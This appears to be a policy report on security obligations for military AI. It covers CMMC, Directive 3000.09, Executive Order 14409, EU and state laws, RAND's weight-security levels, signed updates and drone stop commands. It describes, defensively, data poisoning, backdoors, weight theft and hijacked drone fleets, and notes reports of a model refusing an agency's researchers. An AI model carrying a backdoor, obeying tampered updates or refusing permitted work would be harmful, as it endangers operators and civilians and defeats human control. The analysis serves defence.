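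The first phase began on 10 November 2025 and relies on self-assessment. The second, due to begin a year later, would have required many contractors with sensitive information to get a certificate from an outside assessor. On 13 July 2026 the Pentagon suspended the second phase and all later ones. *Forging the Arsenal of Freedom* (2026), a press release from the Department of War (the administration's preferred name for the Defense Department), attributed the suspension to compliance costs that were driving innovative companies out of defence work and to the need to deliver weapons faster.

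The suspension also affected existing contracts and open tenders. A memo of 3 September told contracting officers to remove the requirement for outside assessments from both, according to MeriTalk's *DOD Codifies Pause of CMMC Phase 2*. The law firm Troutman (2026) had told clients in July to expect the same for the highest level, where government assessors were to do the checking.

If the Pentagon attached AI rules to CMMC in its present form, a developer would itself assess how well it protects its model weights, because the outside audits are suspended. Those audits would have given buyers some independent evidence. Congress wrote section 1513 seven months before the suspension, when the Pentagon still planned to start the audits on time.

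The lost audits would have checked contractors against NIST's 110 requirements for protecting the confidentiality of government information, through measures such as access control, logging and encryption. The requirements do not include looking for poisoned data or testing a model for backdoors, so the audits would not have detected most attacks on a model itself. They would still have been useful for military AI, because an intruder who wants to steal weights or replace an update has to get past the same controls.

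The underlying duties survived. Contractors must still safeguard sensitive defence information under their contracts, and the Pentagon can still send government assessors to selected companies. The Department of War's programme page sets out what the rest must do for themselves:

- Companies with only basic contract information check themselves every year against 15 requirements, and must meet all of them.
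- Companies with more sensitive information check themselves every three years against the 110 requirements. They may leave some unmet at first but must fix them within 180 days.
- At both levels, the company must affirm every year that it complies.

A review of the whole programme was due to finish by 11 September. The Pentagon received more than 1,100 written responses, and its chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, said more than half favoured a pause and some reform. Contractors who would have had to pay for audits had the most reason to respond, so this majority isn't good evidence about whether audits improve security.

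Davies drew two conclusions from the responses at a conference on 9 September. The first was that compliance differs from security, because an assessment shows only a company's position on one day. That is true, but it applies at least as much to self-assessments, which the Pentagon kept. The second was that CMMC had neglected factory equipment and did not explain "how to build cyber resilience for a manufacturing line". This gap affects military AI directly, because an attacker who controls the machine that loads software onto new drones could put the same altered model into all of them.

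By late October the review's task force had outlined several short- and medium-term steps, according to Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026). MeriTalk's *Small Defense Contractors Urge Pentagon to Fix CMMC Data Marking* describes a congressional hearing on 18 November. Lyndon Lattie, who runs a five-person company, said there that the task force had found that clearer marking of controlled information would do most to reduce the number of companies facing audit costs. Another witness said that suppliers can't protect information properly if the government hasn't told them which information needs protection.

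Developers also need controlled information to be clearly marked. A company that fine-tunes a model on controlled drone footage has to know whether the new weights count as controlled information too. Better marking could settle that, but it wouldn't replace the outside check, and the second phase was still on hold at the time of the hearing.

A contractor that misreports its security can face a penalty under the False Claims Act, an American law against seeking government money on false grounds. On 3 November 2026 the Justice Department announced that two related companies, ILC Dover and ILC Astrospace, would pay $13 million to settle such a case. Legal 500's *DOJ Reaches $13 Million False Claims Act Settlement With Defense Contractors* (2026) reports that the government alleged they lacked required security plans and controls and submitted inaccurate assessments while working for customers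 that included the Army and the Missile Defense Agency. The government didn't allege a specific cyberattack or data breach.

The settlement is a good argument for the annual affirmations, because it shows that a company takes a real legal risk when it signs a false one. It is also an argument for outside audits, because it came almost nine years after the alleged failures began in January 2018. A thief who copied a model's weights in the first year would have had about eight years to use them before the settlement.

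### Directive 3000.09

The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023, governs autonomy in weapons. It requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", a phrase it doesn't define. It doesn't require a person to approve each strike.

Several of its other requirements deal with loss of control. A weapon must finish an attack within the time and area that its commander intended. If it can't, it must stop or ask an operator for further input. Designers must protect the weapon against tampering and cyberattack in proportion to the harm that an unintended attack or outside interference could cause. Operators need clear feedback on what the system is doing and a clear procedure for switching its functions on and off. Testing must take place in realistic conditions, against an enemy who adapts.

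The directive also has a rule for semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed vehicles that lose communications. Such a weapon may continue to engage targets that an authorised operator has already chosen, but it must not choose new ones. This limits what an enemy can achieve by jamming the link. The rule does not stop an enemy from forging the operator's choice while the link is working, so the directive relies on its general cybersecurity requirement to prevent forgery.

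Senior officials have to approve most weapons that can select and attack targets on their own, once before formal development and again before the military fields them. The deputy secretary can waive this review if the military need is urgent. Some human-supervised defensive systems are exempt, including those that protect bases and crewed ships from attacks too fast for a person to respond to. The Patriot friendly-fire shootdowns of 2003 suggest that these systems need close review too, although there is a strong argument for letting them react quickly.

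The directive doesn't cover cyber weapons, unarmed vehicles, or decision-support systems such as Maven. So Maven, whose target list an attacker might try to alter, never had to pass the directive's review, although other Pentagon security rules apply to it.

The directive is also an internal order, which the Pentagon can rewrite without asking Congress. Nobody outside the Pentagon can sue to enforce it. In May 2026 Emil Michael agreed that it needed updating, but senators still used the 2023 version as their starting point in June. A revision could strengthen or weaken the directive. To approve drones faster, the Pentagon could hire more reviewers or exempt more systems.

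### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed *Executive Order 14409* (Federal Register, 2026) on 2 June 2026. It is the main federal policy on general-purpose models with dangerous cyber capabilities, and it calls for voluntary cooperation from developers.

The order directs agencies to create a classified test of what models can do in cyber operations. The director of the NSA then decides which results make a model a "covered frontier model". Developers can ask the government whether a model qualifies. If it does, they can give the government access to the model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and can choose those partners together with the government. The order rules out using these provisions to create any mandatory licence or approval before release.

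A measured threshold is better than letting each developer set its own. But the order uses early access mainly to find out what a model can do to other people's systems, and it protects the model itself only indirectly. For example, agencies that receive access must meet requirements on confidentiality and insider risk, but the developer has no new duty to guard its weights.

The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) identifies three ways the voluntary design could leave gaps. Major developers might decline to take part, the definition of a covered model might be too narrow, or the review might be too short to find the dangers. It also warns that government computers holding sensitive details of many companies' models would become a target. This problem would be just as serious under a compulsory scheme.

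The government has some power to act more forcefully in particular cases. The Congressional Research Service notes that the administration required Anthropic to suspend access to a frontier model with advanced cyber capabilities. But other developers can't learn from such an intervention how secure they need to be.

A presidential memorandum of 5 June, NSPM-11, calls for the AI that national security agencies adopt to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. It also directs the Pentagon, the NSA and others to work with industry on the security of data centres and advanced AI. The agencies may share information, run joint tests and offer technical help. A future president can withdraw both the order and the memorandum, as President Trump did in January 2025 with his predecessor's order on AI, which included some similar tasks.

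### The defence bills for 2027

Congress could turn some of these policies into law through the next NDAA, but it had not done so by early December 2026. Both chambers have drafts with AI provisions.

The Senate Armed Services Committee's draft, which the Arms Control Association summarises, sets out what human judgement requires in practice. An operator must be able to supervise an autonomous weapon, intervene in or end its operation, and take manual control through a fail-safe. The weapon must send its controllers enough data to monitor it, and must keep records of the data and logic behind its choice of targets.

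Those records would help investigators tell a malfunction from an attack, but only if an intruder can't alter them. The manual controls also need protection, because an attacker who could imitate the stop command could easily disable a fleet.

The Senate draft would write the directive's review process into law, so the Pentagon could no longer drop it on its own. It would also create a collection of reports on failures, unintended behaviour and near misses, which could reveal a fault shared by several systems before it killed anyone. The collection should include events like the near-boarding of the Chinese ship, if the final definition covers decision-support systems.

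The draft would ban autonomous systems and AI from any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. It wouldn't ban AI from choosing nuclear targets, as a separate bill proposed by Senator Kirsten Gillibrand would. The draft's ban would remove the most direct way for a malfunction or hijack to start a nuclear war, but false warnings would remain a danger.

The House version includes a programme to identify, track and fix AI incidents and vulnerabilities across the Pentagon, according to MeriTalk. It would also add at least three weapons platforms to a trial of near-real-time cyber monitoring. Another provision would speed up the approval, including security authorisation, of AI models for the department's shared platforms. Faster approval could improve security if it gets fixes into use sooner, but it could also leave less time to look for backdoors.

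The two drafts overlap most on incident reporting, so that provision is probably the most likely to survive negotiation. Its value would depend on whether units report honestly and whether anyone reads the reports.

The House passed its version of the NDAA on 22 July by 216 votes to 212, as Lee reported in *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill* (2026). Most Democrats voted against it to protest the Iran war, and Senate Democrats had blocked the Senate's version a week earlier for the same reason. House Republicans also arranged to attach a disputed voter identification bill before sending the NDAA to the Senate. These disputes have little to do with AI.

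In mid-November the two chambers still had to negotiate and pass a common text, and Legal 500 called its future uncertain and politically complicated. Senator Tim Kaine expected Congress to settle it alongside defence funding, according to Defense Daily's *Kaine*. Defense Daily's *Senate Appropriators’ $1.07 Trillion Defense Bill Shifts $69 Billion From Reconciliation Request* reported that few working days remained for the final bills. In early December, even the bill's support for the planned Autonomous Warfare Command looked tenuous, according to Defense Daily's *Vought Says Reconciliation No Longer A Path*.

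Any bill Congress hasn't passed will lapse when its term ends on 3 January 2027. Democrats will then control both chambers and could start again with stronger safeguards, since the Senate's AI provisions largely follow a bill by Democratic senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed. The committee's Republican majority accepted that text, so the safeguards don't seem to be the main obstacle.

### The EU AI Act

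The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, imposes detailed security duties but doesn't apply to systems sold or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. This exemption covers private contractors as well as armed forces. The main legal reason for the exemption is that the EU treaties leave national security to the member states.

The word "exclusively" limits the exclusion. A company that sells the same surveillance system to an army and a police force must meet the Act's requirements for the police version. If an army later lends a military system to the police for ordinary law enforcement, the Act applies to that system too. A system used only for military purposes is exempt, even if it is more dangerous than anything the police use.

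The EU AI Act classifies many police uses of AI as high-risk, including tools for assessing how reliable evidence is, estimating whether someone will commit an offence, and identifying people at a distance by their faces. The makers of high-risk systems must design them to resist attempts by outsiders to change their behaviour. The Act specifically mentions data poisoning, adversarial examples and attacks on confidentiality. It also requires automatic logs and effective human oversight. These duties were due to apply in August 2026, but the EU has postponed them for these systems until 2 December 2027.

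For most of the police uses on the list, the maker assesses its own system, much as American contractors do while the CMMC audits are suspended. National authorities can investigate afterwards and fine a company up to €15 million or 3 percent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Each member state decides whether to fine its public bodies, so a police force that uses a system carelessly may face no fine.

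The high-risk list depends on what a system is for rather than on how much damage a hijacker could do with it. A four-legged police robot that only carries a camera into a building isn't on the list, even though the Unitree flaws would let a stranger take control of such a robot. Another EU law, the Cyber Resilience Act, addresses that problem more directly by forbidding companies to sell connected products with known exploitable flaws and requiring them to provide security updates. As adopted, the law's main duties apply from December 2027, and it too excludes products made exclusively for defence or national security.

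The AI Act has separate duties for the most capable general-purpose models. It presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. A common estimate of training computation is

C ≈ 6ND,

where N is the number of weights and D the number of training tokens. The largest model in the 250-document poisoning study had 13 billion weights and trained on 260 billion tokens, which gives about 2 × 10^22 operations. That is about 500 times below the threshold. The small vision models in mass-produced drones need less computation still, so a threshold of this kind will never reach them.

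Developers above the threshold must test their models against attack, report serious incidents and ensure "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and the hardware it runs on. These duties have applied since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them with fines since August 2026. Because they cover models on the general market, they also improve the security of any commercial model that an army adopts, at least while the developer holds the model file.

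The Act doesn't define "adequate". A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, comes closer to a measurable standard by asking developers to state which attackers they intend to withstand. These must include insiders, as well as outsiders who don't work for a state, but the developer decides whether to add others. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code that year, and Meta refused. A company that doesn't sign still has to satisfy the Commission in some other way.

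### State laws on frontier AI

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations. Each must publish and follow a safety framework that describes how the company protects unreleased weights against unauthorised changes or copying. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation.

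The law requires companies to follow the frameworks they publish, but it doesn't set a minimum level of security, so a vague framework binds a company less than a precise one. Publication may still help, because customers and researchers can compare the frameworks and ask why one developer promises less than another.

Developers also have to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is imminent danger of death or serious injury. But the theft of weights counts as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or injury. If a foreign government stole a model's weights and kept them for later use, the theft alone would not trigger the duty to report. This is a serious weakness, because governments could do most to limit the harm before anyone has used the stolen model.

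SB 53 defines catastrophic risk as a risk of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or of more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident of certain kinds. The definition excludes risks from lawful federal government activity, so a developer doesn't have to plan for harm from a lawful American military operation, but it must still protect the same model from theft.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and follows California's approach in most respects. It gives developers 72 hours to report an incident and creates a supervisory office in the state's financial regulator. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Either law might be struck down, because an order President Trump signed in December 2025 set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court. States also have little power over the Pentagon,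 so their laws can improve security at the companies that develop models but not at the military sites that use them.

### The United Nations talks

Since 2014, states have discussed autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts arms such as landmines and blinding lasers. In 2019 they endorsed eleven guiding principles. Under principle (f), states developing or buying new weapons in this area should consider physical security, safeguards against hacking and false data, and the risk that terrorists acquire the weapons.

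Principle (f) shows that states agreed on the danger early, but under it they need only consider safeguards, and the principles aren't legally binding. A state can comply by discussing safeguards and deciding not to adopt any, and no inspector checks whether the discussion took place.

A group of government experts has since worked on elements of a possible agreement and is due to report to the treaty's Seventh Review Conference, scheduled for 16 to 20 November 2026. Many states want to ban autonomous weapons that can't be used lawfully and to regulate the rest. The UN secretary-general called for a binding treaty by 2026. The talks require consensus, so a single state can block a text.

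An agreement at the conference would not have bound any state by December. A new protocol to this treaty enters into force six months after 20 states have consented to it, and it binds only the states that join. States with large military AI programmes could stay out, as the United States, Russia and China have stayed out of the treaty that bans anti-personnel mines.

Article 36 of the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires member states to determine whether using a new weapon would break international law before they adopt it. A reviewer could reasonably ask whether an enemy could turn the weapon on civilians, but the article contains nothing about security, and each state judges its own weapons. The United States hasn't joined the protocol, though the Pentagon conducts legal reviews of weapons under its own rules.

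### Who checks, and what follows a breach

The table sets out the main duties as they stood in early December 2026.

| Duty | Whom it binds | Who checks | Sanction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Department-wide AI security policy (section 1512) | The Pentagon | Congressional committees, through a report | None in the section |
| AI security framework, including protection of weights (section 1513) | Pentagon AI suppliers, once contract rules exist | Not settled | Not settled |
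| Protection of sensitive defence information (CMMC and contract terms) | Defence contractors | The contractor, with some government assessments | Loss of contracts; False Claims Act penalties |
| Human judgement, testing and protection against tampering (Directive 3000.09) | The Pentagon, for weapons only | Senior Pentagon officials, unless the deputy secretary waives the review | Refusal of approval; internal discipline |
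| Early government access to models with strong cyber capabilities (Executive Order 14409) | No developer, since taking part is voluntary | The NSA and other agencies | None |
| Human intervention, fail-safes, incident records and a ban on AI nuclear launch decisions (Senate draft for 2027) | Nobody yet; the Pentagon if it passes | The Pentagon's test office and senior officials | None yet |
| Security of high-risk police systems (EU AI Act, from December 2027) | Makers and police users | Usually the maker first, then national authorities | Up to €15 million or 3 percent of turnover; states decide whether to fine public bodies |
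| Adequate security for the most capable general models (EU AI Act) | Developers of models with systemic risk | European Commission | Up to €15 million or 3 percent of turnover |
| Published safety framework and incident reports (California) | Large frontier developers | State attorney general and emergency services office | Up to $1 million per violation |
| Similar duties in New York, from January 2027 | Large frontier developers | New office in the state's financial regulator | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million |
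| Consideration of safeguards against hacking (UN guiding principle (f)) | No state legally | Nobody | None |

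## What would a strict security obligation require, and of whom?

A strict security obligation would specify which attackers a system must withstand, require independent tests against them, and assign each protective measure to the organisation that can carry it out. No rule now in force for military AI does all of this. Section 1513's strictest tier comes closest, but it calls only for protection "similar" to that of national security systems. The right measures also depend on whether theft or tampering is the greater danger, and that differs between a large general-purpose model and a small one inside a drone.

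### Why one stolen copy is enough

Training a leading model costs far more than running it. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) cites a reported $78 million to train OpenAI's GPT-4 and an estimate of less than half a cent per thousand tokens to run a frontier model. At half a cent, the training bill would pay for more than 15 trillion tokens. A thief who copies the weights pays only the running costs. The thief also needs to know the network's architecture, but may be able to infer it from the weights.

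If someone steals a model's weights, changing passwords may keep the thief from getting back in, but the owner can't recall the copy, and the thief can pass it on. In 2023, Meta gave the weights of its LLaMA model to approved researchers, and within about a week someone had posted them for anyone to download.

A stolen model loses value as newer ones overtake it, so a theft matters most in the first year or two. That may still be long enough for a hostile state to use the model in cyberattacks or, if it is a targeting model, to work out which paint patterns fool it.

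### RAND's five security levels

RAND matches five security levels (SL1 to SL5) to five classes of attacker. Each level includes everything required at the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Some of the measures it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs and untargeted mass attacks | Multifactor login, access logs, basic staff training |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Storage of weights on servers only, guarded data centres, outside security reviews |
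| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, terrorist groups, disloyal employees | Software that lets staff use the weights but makes copying hard, approval by several people for sensitive access, two independent layers of defence |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hackers | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave, vetting of investors, four independent layers |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network for stored weights, supervised access for everyone, eight independent layers |

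The levels draw on interviews with more than 30 experts and a list of 38 ways to steal weights, from unpatched software to bribery and armed break-ins. Strength against one kind of attack doesn't make up for weakness against another, so a company with excellent network security can still lose its weights if someone bribes an engineer.

The 110 NIST requirements that the suspended CMMC audits would have checked are a single item in RAND's SL3, the level meant to stop criminal gangs. A contractor that passed such an audit would therefore have met only part of RAND's standard for stopping a criminal gang, and even less of its standard for stopping a foreign intelligence service.

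SL4's limit on outgoing data makes large models slow to steal. Suppose a data centre sends its users a total of 100,000 tokens a second, at about four bytes each. If the hardware caps outgoing data at that rate, 400 kilobytes a second, a thief using the whole connection would need 29 days to copy out a one-terabyte model, which gives guards weeks to notice. Some of RAND's experts called this measure extremely useful, while others thought it would fail and would badly hamper legitimate work. It does little for small models, since a 20-megabyte drone model would get out in 50 seconds.

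The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but not about the higher levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. An SL4 label therefore reflects specialists' judgement, and nobody has measured how often an SL4 site would withstand an attack. RAND says its lists are neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime, so simply copying them into law would use them for something they weren't designed for.

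### How close anyone is to the top

RAND concluded in 2024 that SL5 was not yet possible and that reaching it would probably require help from the national security community. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), developed with AI companies and government partners, builds on SP 800-53, NIST's catalogue of security controls. Its first edition concentrates on measures that organisations must plan years ahead, such as constructing buildings and buying hardware, and leaves many other necessary controls to existing standards and later editions. So no company could comply with a law that required SL5 within twelve months.

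Companies also can't reach SL5 alone. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) argues that it needs isolated sites in secure locations and counterintelligence support against foreign infiltrators. Nevo, RAND's lead author, makes a similar case for government involvement in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, which proposes a national programme. People who work on AI security have an interest in seeing more of it, but the point about counterintelligence is hard to dispute. A company can screen job applicants, but it can't tap a foreign embassy's telephones to find out which of the company's engineers a spy has approached.

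The leading developers' current security levels are not public. *Security*, a talk hosted by the research group FAR.AI on data centres, reports that some researchers still kept weights on their own laptops, though the speaker expected this to become rarer. Any developer that allowed this would fail SL2. In May 2025, Anthropic announced stricter protection for the weights of Claude Opus 4, including limits on outgoing data and two-person approval for access. It did not claim that these measures would stop the most sophisticated state attackers. Practices may have improved since then, but without outside inspections a military customer can rely only on the developer's account.

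Even perfect protection of the weights would leave other secrets exposed. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* deals with one of these, the knowledge of how to build better models, which an employee can give away in a brief conversation. More importantly for weapons, *Securing AI Model Weights* covers only theft and deliberately leaves out data poisoning. Banerjee and Aarne found no equivalent framework for protecting a model against tampering. Under a law that required only SL4, a drone fleet's weights could be kept secret and still contain a backdoor.

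### The attacker that nuclear plants must withstand

American nuclear power plants must already defend against a threat defined by their regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which calls it the design basis threat. The version adopted in 2007 describes trained attackers who are willing to die, carry automatic weapons and explosives, may come in several groups and may have help from an insider. It also includes vehicle bombs and cyberattacks. Plant owners know how many attackers they must be able to repel, but the public doesn't. A 2005 law required the NRC to stage mock attacks at each plant at least once every three years.

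This approach would suit military AI because it defines how much security a company needs and makes two plants comparable. It also measures results, so a plant that has bought all the right fences can still fail a mock attack. RAND's attacker classes could serve as a starting point, and the government could add secret details.

The nuclear rule, however, doesn't require plant owners to defend against enemies of the United States, including foreign governments, because that is considered the state's job. For military AI, foreign governments are the most important attackers. A security law would have to either require companies to withstand them, which RAND considers impossible at the highest level, or specify which part of the defence the government will provide.

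Industry can also weaken the definition. In *Nuclear Power Plants* (2006), GAO reported that NRC staff had dropped certain weapons from a draft after the industry objected. GAO said this made the NRC appear to be considering what companies could reasonably defend against rather than what terrorists might do. Defence contractors would have the same reason to lobby.

Three years between tests would be far too long for AI. The UK AI Security Institute estimated in February 2026 that the length of the cyber tasks that models can complete was doubling every 4.7 months. If that pace continued, the length would grow about 200-fold in three years, and the attacker described in the rule would be badly out of date. Even at half that pace, a yearly review would make more sense.

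### Nuclear locks and the two-person rule

The American armed forces use "surety" for the measures that keep nuclear weapons safe, secure and under authorised control. Under the two-person rule, nobody may be alone with a weapon or its critical parts. Each person must know the procedure well enough to notice if the other does something wrong. Many weapons also contain a permissive action link, a lock that blocks arming until someone enters the right code. In 1962 President Kennedy ordered these locks for American weapons in Europe. Later versions disable the weapon after too many wrong attempts.

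These measures must prevent a weapon from working without authority but let it work at once on a valid order. The two aims conflict. Suppose each officer has a 1 percent chance of working for the enemy and is unreachable 5 percent of the time, independently of the others. If one officer can authorise an action, the risk of betrayal is 1 percent and the risk of delay is 5 percent. Requiring two officers out of two cuts the risk of betrayal to 0.01 percent but nearly doubles the risk of delay, to 9.75 percent. Requiring any two out of three puts the risk of betrayal at about 0.03 percent and the risk of delay at about 0.7 percent, both lower than with a single officer.

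Two-person approval works well for software. An update server can refuse to release new weights until two of three officers have approved them with separate keys. Requiring two people to approve every shot wouldn't work for a fleet that makes hundreds of attacks a day, so the rule should apply to actions that affect many drones at once, such as an update, a new target area or a change of keys.

The locks used on nuclear weapons would only partly work for military AI. Designers bury a permissive action link deep inside a warhead, so that a thief who tries to get around it will probably ruin the weapon. A thief who copies a model's weights can leave the lock behind and run the model on an ordinary computer. A drone can still have a real lock on its firing circuit, because an attacker needs that particular drone to fire its weapon.

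The practice of counting warheads doesn't carry over to AI models. In August 2007, an American bomber crew unknowingly flew six nuclear warheads from North Dakota to Louisiana, and about 36 hours passed before anyone noticed. The error came to light because the warheads were physical objects in the wrong place. When someone copies a file, the original stays where it was, so the owner has to detect the copying itself. Warhead designs also rarely change, while a drone's model may change every month, and approval for one version doesn't cover the next.

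### What the main measures would involve

Signed updates are the most important protection against tampering. A message authentication code is good enough for ordinary orders, but anyone who extracts its key from a captured drone can forge messages to that drone. With a digital signature, the operator keeps a private key that signs updates, and the drones carry a public key that can only check them, so a captured drone doesn't contain the signing key. The signature should also cover a version number, and the drone should reject any update with a lower number than the one installed. Otherwise an attacker could reinstall an old, genuine update with a known flaw. In the SolarWinds attack, the company signed software that intruders had already altered, so two teams should build each update on separate computers and compare the results before anyone signs it.

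Isolating the training and update servers from the internet removes the easiest ways in. But data and software still have to reach them, and Stuxnet got into an isolated Iranian network, probably on USB drives. Each transfer therefore has to be inspected, and equipment that only lets data in can keep an intruder from sending anything out.

The developer should keep a provenance record for training data that lists where each file came from, who labelled it and a hash of its contents. If a supplier turns out to be working for an enemy, the developer can use the record to find everything the supplier delivered and every model trained on that data. The record can't prove that a label is correct.

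Staged updates and varied suppliers both limit correlated failure, but both need tighter definitions than they usually get. Two suppliers that have each fine-tuned the same base model should count as one, because a backdoor in the base model could survive in both. When an update repairs a flaw, staging leaves the last drones to receive it vulnerable longest. The operator therefore needs a faster route for emergencies, and the law should require the same signatures on that route as on the normal one, because an attacker would otherwise pretend that every update was urgent.

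Independent attack testing should follow nuclear practice, with testers who know the design and act as both insiders and outsiders. They should report to someone who can refuse approval. Between tests, the operator can check a drone daily by giving it a fixed set of images and comparing its answers with the approved model's. A difference would indicate changed weights or a damaged camera chip, but the check would miss a dormant backdoor.

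Companies should have to file an incident report when they discover a theft. Under California's law, the report is due when someone dies from the theft. The reports should go to every operator that uses the same model. AGORA's text of section 1513 lists continuous monitoring and incident reporting among the subjects the Pentagon's framework must cover, so the Pentagon could require all this without a new law.

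### The stop command as a target

An operator needs a way to stop a hijacked fleet. But an enemy has a strong reason to forge a command that stops 1,000 drones, since it would disable the fleet without an attack. An enemy who has hijacked the drones will instead try to jam the command, which authentication can't prevent.

One way to disarm a hijacked drone even when its signals are jammed is to make its permission to fire expire. The weapon fires only if it has received a signed permission within the last T minutes, so the operator can disarm it by not renewing the permission. With T = 30, a hijacked drone stays armed for at most half an hour after the operator stops renewing. But an enemy who jams the link for half an hour also disarms every drone in the area that is still under the operator's control. A shorter T limits the danger from hijacking but makes it easier to disarm drones by jamming,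 so the operator should choose T for each mission and be able to explain the choice afterwards.

A circuit separate from the drone's main computer should check the permission. Otherwise, an intruder who controls that computer could skip the check. The circuit also needs its own clock, because if it took the time from GPS, a spoofer could keep an expired permission working.

"Stop" can also mean several things. Holding fire usually does the least harm, so a single officer should be able to order it, although a forged order to hold fire could be as deadly as a hijack for an air defence battery under missile attack. Cutting the engines of drones over a city could kill people on the ground, so that order should need two officers. Giving each group of drones its own stop key limits how many drones someone with a stolen key could stop, but stopping the whole fleet then takes more messages.

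### Who controls a deployed model

Anthropic and the Pentagon fell out in 2026 over who may decide how a model is used after delivery. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) documents the facts unusually well. Since March 2025 the Pentagon had used Claude Gov, a version of Anthropic's model for national security work, through other companies' platforms. The usage policy allowed the analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

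These limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic could not enforce them technically or directly see how the Pentagon used the model. A safeguard in Claude Gov gave each prompt a risk score, but Anthropic had no access to the scores and the safeguard could not block anything.

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic that it would put Claude on GenAI.mil only if the company accepted "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept two, arguing among other things that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing. At a meeting on 24 February, Hegseth said that other suppliers "would never hold any veto power over" the department. He threatened either to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk or to force it to provide the model under the Defense Production Act, a law for obtaining essential goods. The government designated the company a supply chain risk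 within days.

The official justification for the designation relied on the claim that Anthropic kept backdoor access to its deployed model. In court, the government backed away from that claim and conceded that the technology was no riskier than any other "black box" model. On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin ruled that the designation was unlawful and that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism.

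A month later, the federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold another designation, made under a different law. According to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*, the law in the California case concerns sabotage by an "adversary", while the law in the Washington case covers manipulation by "any person". Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) reports that the majority found it enough that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory push updates to it.

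The majority also relied on evidence that Claude had refused to answer researchers at one agency and that Anthropic had said a possible military operation would violate its terms, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026). The refusals seem to be the ones that Judge Lin had rejected as evidence of sabotage. The ones she considered occurred while the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic worked with the government to fix the problem. The dissenting judge thought that this law, too, required malicious intent.

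On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to grant it, because the court has reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive since 2018.

The Washington ruling matters for other suppliers because every developer trains its model and could in theory send an update. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* warns that the government could use the law against any domestic company whose restrictions conflict with military needs. A developer that wants to avoid this has a reason to give up its restrictions and its ability to supply quick repairs, but losing that ability would make the model less secure.

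If the operator's systems accept only updates that the operator has signed, the developer can't push one without consent, which solves much of the problem. The developer can still influence the model's behavior through training, which may have taught it to refuse some requests. A refusal during an operation could lead to deaths, whatever the developer intended. The contract should therefore require the developer to disclose the refusals it knows about, and the operator to test for others before relying on the model.

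Forethought favours almost the opposite arrangement, in which a developer can technically enforce its terms of service, because a leader trying to seize power couldn't remove those terms alone. That is a real benefit, but the same mechanism would let a private company stop the model remotely, and a foreign spy who stole the company's keys could disable it during a war. For targeting systems, it seems safer to leave the controls with the operator, put the limits on use into law, and keep records that an outside inspector can read. This gives up some protection against a lawless commander, who may ignore the inspector. If a legislature prefers a technical limit, it should divide the keys so that neither the company nor the commander can use them alone.

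### Dividing the duties

Security duties should go to whoever has the access needed to carry them out. Anthropic couldn't see Claude Gov in use inside the Pentagon, so it could not have detected a hijack there, and a law making it responsible for that monitoring would have achieved nothing. Section 1513 allows duties to be assigned by access, since it directs the Pentagon to fit its requirements to the different tasks of developing, deploying, storing and hosting a model.

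The developer should protect the weights and training data, search for backdoors, disclose known weaknesses and supply fixes for as long as the model is in service. If it hosts the model itself, it should also monitor the servers. The integrator should secure the connections between components, build the update mechanism and the stop circuit, and pass on any flaw it learns about from either side. The operator should hold the signing keys, protect the networks in the field, train the crews, keep the logs and decide where the system is fit for use. The Cipher Brief's former intelligence official wants developers and the Pentagon to design the tests together, which is sensible because the tests require knowledge of both the model and the mission. But the operator should be the one to sign the result, because its commanders will rely on it.

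Forethought adds that security at AI companies should hold up even against senior executives. Military security should likewise hold up against generals, because a two-person rule gives no protection against a commander who can waive it for himself.

The government should also specify which attackers companies must defend against, warn them about foreign operations and help vet people with access to the most dangerous models. If a developer has no military customer, only a general law could impose security obligations on it.

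### One targeting model in 1,000 drones

Suppose an army buys 1,000 armed drones that all run the same vision model. It loses 100 drones a year, and the enemy has a 5 percent chance of recovering each one with its memory readable. The chance that the enemy gets the model's weights within a year is 1 − 0.95^100, or more than 99 percent. Encryption can lower that figure, but those who write the security obligation should assume that the enemy will eventually have the model, and concentrate on keeping the enemy from changing the army's copies.

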